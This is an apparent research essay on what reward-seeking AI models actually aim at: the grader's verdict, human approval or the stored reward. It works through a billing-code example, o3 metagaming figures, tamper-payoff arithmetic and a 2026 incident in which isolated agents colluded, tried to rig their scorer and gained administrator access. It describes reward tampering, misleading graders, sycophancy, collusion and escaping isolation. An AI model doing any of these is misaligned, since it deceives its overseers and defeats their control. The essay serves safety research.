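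Safety training had uneven effects. Between the late snapshot and the released version of o3, metagaming fell from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible coding task. On the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the test with the threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop on the log task means that the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. They also saw reasoning about reward increase again when safety-trained models received more capabilities training. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

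### An experiment to separate the referents

The contrastive method could test verdict, approval and stored reward against one another if the documents described a training process in which each favoured different code. The documents could use Python's three common ways of inserting a value into text: f-strings, the format method and the percent sign. In the invented process, an automated grader gives its best verdicts to code that uses one of these, human raters reviewing the same code prefer another, and a conversion error makes the software store the highest rewards for the third.

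There are six ways to match three styles with three referents, so the experiment needs six copies of the model, one for each matching. If the model always writes f-strings, its answers match each referent in exactly two of the six copies, so this habit doesn't favour any referent.

Suppose that the probability of a style is proportional to exp(a + b), where a is the model's existing liking for the style and b is the influence of the referent that the documents attach to it. Take two copies that differ only in swapping the styles for the verdict and the stored reward. Let V be the share of answers in the verdict's style and S the share in the stored reward's style. Then

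½ [log(V₁ / S₁) + log(V₂ / S₂)] = b(verdict) − b(stored reward)

because the model's liking for each style appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As an invented example, let the first copy write 60% f-strings, the verdict's style, and 20% percent signs, the stored reward's style. After the swap, the second copy writes 30% percent signs and 45% f-strings. The second copy on its own seems to follow the stored reward. But the two logarithms are 1.10 and −0.41, with an average of 0.35, so the verdict has about 1.4 times the pull of the stored reward.

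The researchers would also need to check that the model remembers all three preferences equally well. Otherwise, a referent could seem to have no influence only because learning about another one made the model worse at recalling it. In Højmark and colleagues' study, the leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b correctly recalled what EU law favoured 100% of the time when its documents covered EU law alone, but only 27% of the time when they also covered leadership's preference.

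A more basic problem is that the documents would teach the distinction they are meant to test. A model with only a vague idea of doing well would learn from them that verdicts and stored rewards can differ, so its later choice might not reflect what it wanted before. Repeating the experiment on several snapshots from one training run would help, because every snapshot would learn the same distinction from the same documents. If later snapshots favoured the stored reward more, the most likely cause would be the training between them.

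A simpler version would use two automated graders with opposite criteria. In the documents, one grader's verdicts determine the weight updates, while the developers only record the other's. A model that wants reward or reinforcement has a reason to prefer the first grader, but one that wants good verdicts for their own sake does not.

Neither version tests whether one concept covers many kinds of grader. To test this, researchers could train a model with reinforcement learning on unit tests alone, then use documents to tell it that a test suite, a rubric, a reward model and a human rater each reward different things. If the reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to all four, even on tasks unrelated to code, that would be good evidence for a general concept. If the model had learned only a bundle of habits, it should become more responsive only to the test suite.

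## Whether the cheapest referent is the dangerous one

Models that pursue a high stored reward, a good verdict or a person's approval may all write the same program in training. They would behave differently, and pose different risks, if they had opportunities that training rarely offered.

Suppose an agent has to write a program that calculates bills. Hidden tests check the program, a grading model applies a rubric to the code, and a customer reads the agent's report and rates the work. The program has a rounding error that the agent can't fix. The agent could overwrite the stored reward, mislead the grading model with a false comment in the code, or please the customer by leaving the error out of its report.

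### Three goals with the same opportunities

A capable model that wanted a high stored reward would overwrite the number if it was likely enough to succeed. Say that the flawed program would earn 0.8, that tampering succeeds with probability p and sets the reward to M, and that a failed attempt earns 0. Tampering then has the higher expected reward when

pM > 0.8

If the software rejects any reward above 1, the model needs a better than 80% chance of success. If there is no limit and the model can write 1,000, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. The model would mislead the grader or please the customer only because their scores affect the number. Once it controlled the number, it would have no reason to do either, though it might try to stop anyone from changing the number back.

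Developers could give the model a high number with almost no money or effort, so they could offer one in return for good behaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* proposes deals of this kind, but warns that anyone else who can promise reward, including another AI system, could get the model's help for just as little.

If a model's goal is good verdicts, its options depend on whether it treats the grader as fixed. If it does, overwriting the number wouldn't help, because the program would still have failed. It would do better to mislead the grading model, for example with a comment claiming that the rounding follows an accounting standard. If it treats the grader as something it can change, it may replace the tests with ones that accept anything. But many verdicts have a ceiling, since a program can't do better than pass. If honest work passes with probability q and tampering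 with probability t, the model gains from tampering only when t is greater than q. That is seldom true on an easy task, but on an impossible task any chance that tampering will pass is enough.

Even if it never tampers, such a model may do work that only looks good. Redwood Research calls this "Potemkin work" and considers it perhaps the biggest drawback of fitness-seeking. The worry is greatest for research on AI safety, which is hard to check. Research that makes AI more capable is easier to check, because one can run an experiment and see whether benchmark scores rise. A company that used these models for both might speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and have false confidence in its safety plans. But a model may also do poor work because it never learned to do well on tasks where nobody could give it feedback.

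A short goal that leaves the details to the model's beliefs also makes the model easier to redirect. If the model wants good verdicts, developers mainly have to change what it believes its grader rewards. Redwood Research expects that a little training with a better grader could do this, or even an honest description of the grader in the prompt, if the model has learned to trust such descriptions.

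A model that wants approval would leave the rounding error out of its report if the customer was unlikely to notice. It would admit the error to a careful customer who valued candour, so its honesty depends on whom it is trying to please. The model has no direct use for the stored number, and it would lose approval if anyone caught it tampering with that number. More capable versions might influence the customer instead, by learning which compliments work or by making the customer less demanding. Redwood Research describes a similar model that wants above all for things to look good to its developers, and for them never to notice anything they would want to fix. Redwood considers this motive highly natural and thinks it could be hard to detect.

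### In deployment

Deployment has no stored reward to raise, so a model that seeks reward may act as if it were still in training. Training somewhat reinforces this habit, because a model that drops it whenever it believes training is over will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. But the reinforcement may be weak if real deployment makes the model more confident that training is over than it ever was during training.

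If the model doesn't act this way, its other motives gain influence. These could be good, so a partly virtuous model might do better safety research once it believed nobody was scoring it. They could also include a slight desire for long-term power. Redwood Research also worries about a model that sees striking evidence that no reward exists and begins to reflect on what it wants. The outcome would be hard to predict, but the model seems somewhat likely to end up with long-term goals, since wanting immediate reward gives it little reason to preserve that desire. An instance that acquired a long-term goal might then spread it to others through memory files or shared messages.

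A wish for good verdicts should carry over to deployment more easily. Code still has to pass tests, and where nobody is checking, the model can write for the grader it would expect. A wish for approval carries over most easily because there is usually a user to please. Sycophancy is therefore the risk that depends least on whether the model thinks it is in training.

### Danger and distance along the chain

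Redwood Research claims that motives aimed further along the causal chain tend to be more dangerous and harder to notice. Its main examples are schemers and models that seek influence in deployment. A model that seeks influence may do nothing alarming until it can confidently take control, after which nobody can remove it.

Applied to the three goals in the billing example, the claim makes the stored reward the most dangerous, because it comes last. The claim was not meant to rank them, since Redwood Research treats the reward model's score and the stored reward as nearly the same target. The ranking would be reassuring, because the verdict seems simplest to represent when different tasks have different graders, and approval may be simpler still in the language of everyday writing. The classic story, in which an AI system seizes control of its reward signal and defends it against people,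 would then depend on a goal that training is less likely to produce.

Misleading judges and flattering people would remain, and these may be harder to notice than tampering. If the graders' scores add up to 1.4 and the stored reward is 1,000, comparing the two numbers reveals the tampering. But if a false comment has fooled the grading model, the stored reward matches the scores and the records look normal. Among these three goals, the more dangerous ones aren't clearly harder to detect.

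Simplicity doesn't rule out goals at the far end of the chain either. Redwood Research considers it about as plausible that a model wants influence in deployment as that it seeks reward, even immediately after training. A search for the simplest goal could miss that possibility if it stopped at the stored reward.

### What an honest test can reveal

In an honest test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for misbehaving, for example by giving it full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container.

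This offer suits a model that wants a high stored reward. A model that wants a good verdict from a fixed grader may decline it, and so look trustworthy, because it doesn't value the number without the verdict. To tempt this model, developers would have to promise that the real grader will pass a sabotaged program. It is hard to design any offer for a model that wants the developers' approval, because if they sincerely approve of an action, doing it is hardly misbehaviour, and if they don't, they have no approval to offer. The test is therefore least informative about these two goals, which may be the simplest.

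Another check is to keep some high-quality graders out of training and have them grade the model's work afterwards. If the training graders score the work much higher than the held-out graders do, the model has probably learned to exploit the training graders. This could expose false comments and flattering reports, but it wouldn't identify the motive, because a schemer might also exploit graders to survive training.

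Honest tests also work only if the model believes the offer. A reputation for honesty might help, but training against failed tests could teach the model to distrust the next offer.

Rejecting the models that fail also changes the mix of models that remain. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which 90 want reward and 10 want to stay deployed. If 80% of the reward-seekers believe the offer and accept it, rejecting them leaves 18 reward-seekers and all 10 of the others. Fewer misaligned models remain, but the share that wants to stay deployed rises from 10% to 36%. Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to make this worse. A company that keeps detecting misalignment must deploy a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind its competitors.

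### How long the episode seems

A model that seeks reward on the current episode can plan only as far ahead as it expects the episode to last. If its task is to build one training environment, the reward will probably arrive before the model could take control of anything important. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, taking control may look like a practical way to secure the reward. Redwood Research doubts that such an unambitious goal would directly motivate taking over the world, but thinks a sufficiently capable model might find force more reliable than depending on unpredictable people.

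Developers could therefore ask many agents to make separate, limited improvements to training, instead of telling one agent to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. This would make the agents collaborate less well, much as bureaucracy slows down a large organisation. The approach also works only if the agents believe they will be scored separately, and they may find ways to collude.

Short episodes reduce the other risks much less. A model can mislead a grading model with one false comment or please a customer with one omission. Even overwriting a number may take only a few commands, and a shorter episode mainly limits the model's opportunity to defend the new number against correction.

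A model's interpretation of "my" can also extend its concern beyond the current episode. A model that regards every copy of itself as "me" might sacrifice its own score so that later copies score better. Its goal would still be reward, but it would have reasons to cooperate and plan ahead that a model concerned only with the present task would lack.

### When a vague goal has to become precise

The simplicity of a grader's verdict or of "doing well on this" as a goal may offer less protection than it seems to. In most training, a model with a vague goal never has to decide whether a high number without good work counts as doing well. If it discovers that it can write the number itself, it may decide that the number is enough. The simple goal it learned in training would then have become a desire for stored reward.

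Training can push a model towards this interpretation. Suppose that seven of eight answers to a prompt earn 0.5, and the eighth overwrites its own reward with 10. The average rises to about 1.69, so the tampering answer has an advantage of +8.31 and each of the others has −1.19. If the software also divides by the standard deviation, the advantages become +2.65 and −0.38, and they would be the same if the tampered reward were ten million. Either way, the update makes the seven ordinary answers less likely and strengthens whatever led the model to tamper, which could include the thought that doing well means getting a high number.

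But this push exists only if the model tampers during training and the software uses the altered number. A model that first gets the opportunity in deployment has to rely on what it has already learned. People usually describe a student who alters the school's records as a cheat, not as someone who did well in the exam, but they have also written many stories about AI systems that seize their own reward. Scruples may not prevent tampering anyway, since the late snapshot of o3 broke its promise far more often when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing the task. The reply therefore makes the classic story possible for a model with a simple goal, but the story then depends on an extra step that may not happen.

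### Whether mixing graders protects

Using several graders might help, because an answer that fools one may not fool the rest. How much it helps depends on the formula that combines them. In the billing example, suppose a false claim about accounting standards convinces the grading model but costs some of the customer's trust. With invented scores:

| What the agent does | Tests | Rubric | Customer | Reward if average | Reward if lowest score |
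|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Misleads the grading model | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Misleads the grading model and the customer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Overwrites the stored reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the reward is an average, fooling one grader earns more than the honest report. Taking the lowest score removes that gain, and even fooling two graders only equals the honest report because the tests still give 0.8. But a single faulty grader can then hold down the reward for excellent work. Neither formula prevents the tampering in the last row, because the model changes the number after the software has combined the scores.

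Graders also protect less when they share weaknesses. If each of three graders misses a particular deception 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If all three use the same underlying model, the figure could be close to 20%.

Redwood Research argues that a grader which is a copy of the model, and wants only its own reward, has no obvious reason to hide the model's misbehaviour, since doing so risks a low score and gains it nothing. The grader has less reason to report misbehaviour that is too subtle for developers to recognise, because reporting it may earn no reward. The model might also persuade the grader that the model will be able to reward its silence later. Copies that want to stay deployed have a stronger reason to collude, because exposing one could lead developers to withdraw them all.

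Mixing graders also has a drawback, because it favours general goals, such as satisfying whatever scores the answer or raising the stored reward, over a habit of fooling one judge in one way. A developer could therefore reduce successful deceptions in training and still make a model more likely to learn the general goal of scoring well.

### Experiments and incidents

Language models sometimes tamper with their reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that a model that had learned milder ways of gaming its tasks in training occasionally went on to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. Training the model not to game the easier tasks made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. The behaviour is consistent with wanting a higher stored reward. But the code produces the number that gets stored, so a model that wanted a good verdict and saw its grader as changeable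 could have edited the same code.

Later cases come from ordinary training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent broke into the environment that held the original, copied the library and earned a high reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which its interface didn't allow, so it gained administrator access to the machine and changed the time. Both agents made their work meet the stated test without altering a score, which fits aiming for a good verdict or just completing the task as written. A model can break through security boundaries without any interest in the stored reward.

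The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was much larger. It grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

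Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, alter the records of what they had done, and interfere with the scoring itself. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

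The grader's verdict is the referent that best fits this evidence. The agents already had the correct answer and were trying to find out what a judge would make of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they had read about a published version of the scorer, but the company's version checked only the flag, so the judge they had in mind didn't exist and their further work gained them nothing. A model with a short goal and a false belief about its grader would behave this way.

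The choice of tasks also fits the earlier comparison between honest work and tampering. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. But a model that was only trying to retrieve the flag would also have looked for help mainly on tasks it couldn't do.

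A wish for human approval fits less well. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and Greenblatt says they rarely seemed motivated to. However, the agents expected an automated scorer, so they had little reason to think about people. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. That might reflect a wish for someone's approval, or a habit, learned in training, of deferring to other agents.

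Some agents ended their runs so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted, which is also evidence against a simple wish for reward on the agent's own task. Many agents had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and believed that this would disqualify them, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Ending the run could equally reflect a broad drive to cooperate, or a concept of "my reward" that included other copies of the model. Reasoning about a scorer also doesn't show whether an agent wants the verdict or the score that follows it, because an agent that wants the score needs to know how the scorer decides. METR's investigation focused mostly on July 7 to 13 and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts.

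On July 19, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reports that they also gained access to authentication tokens for several services, including one that manages the company's passwords and keys. Such access might let an agent take over its own scoring, as in the classic tampering story. But it could be equally useful for pursuing a verdict, a score or a stored reward, or for making an impossible task solvable, so we can't tell from it which of these the agents wanted.
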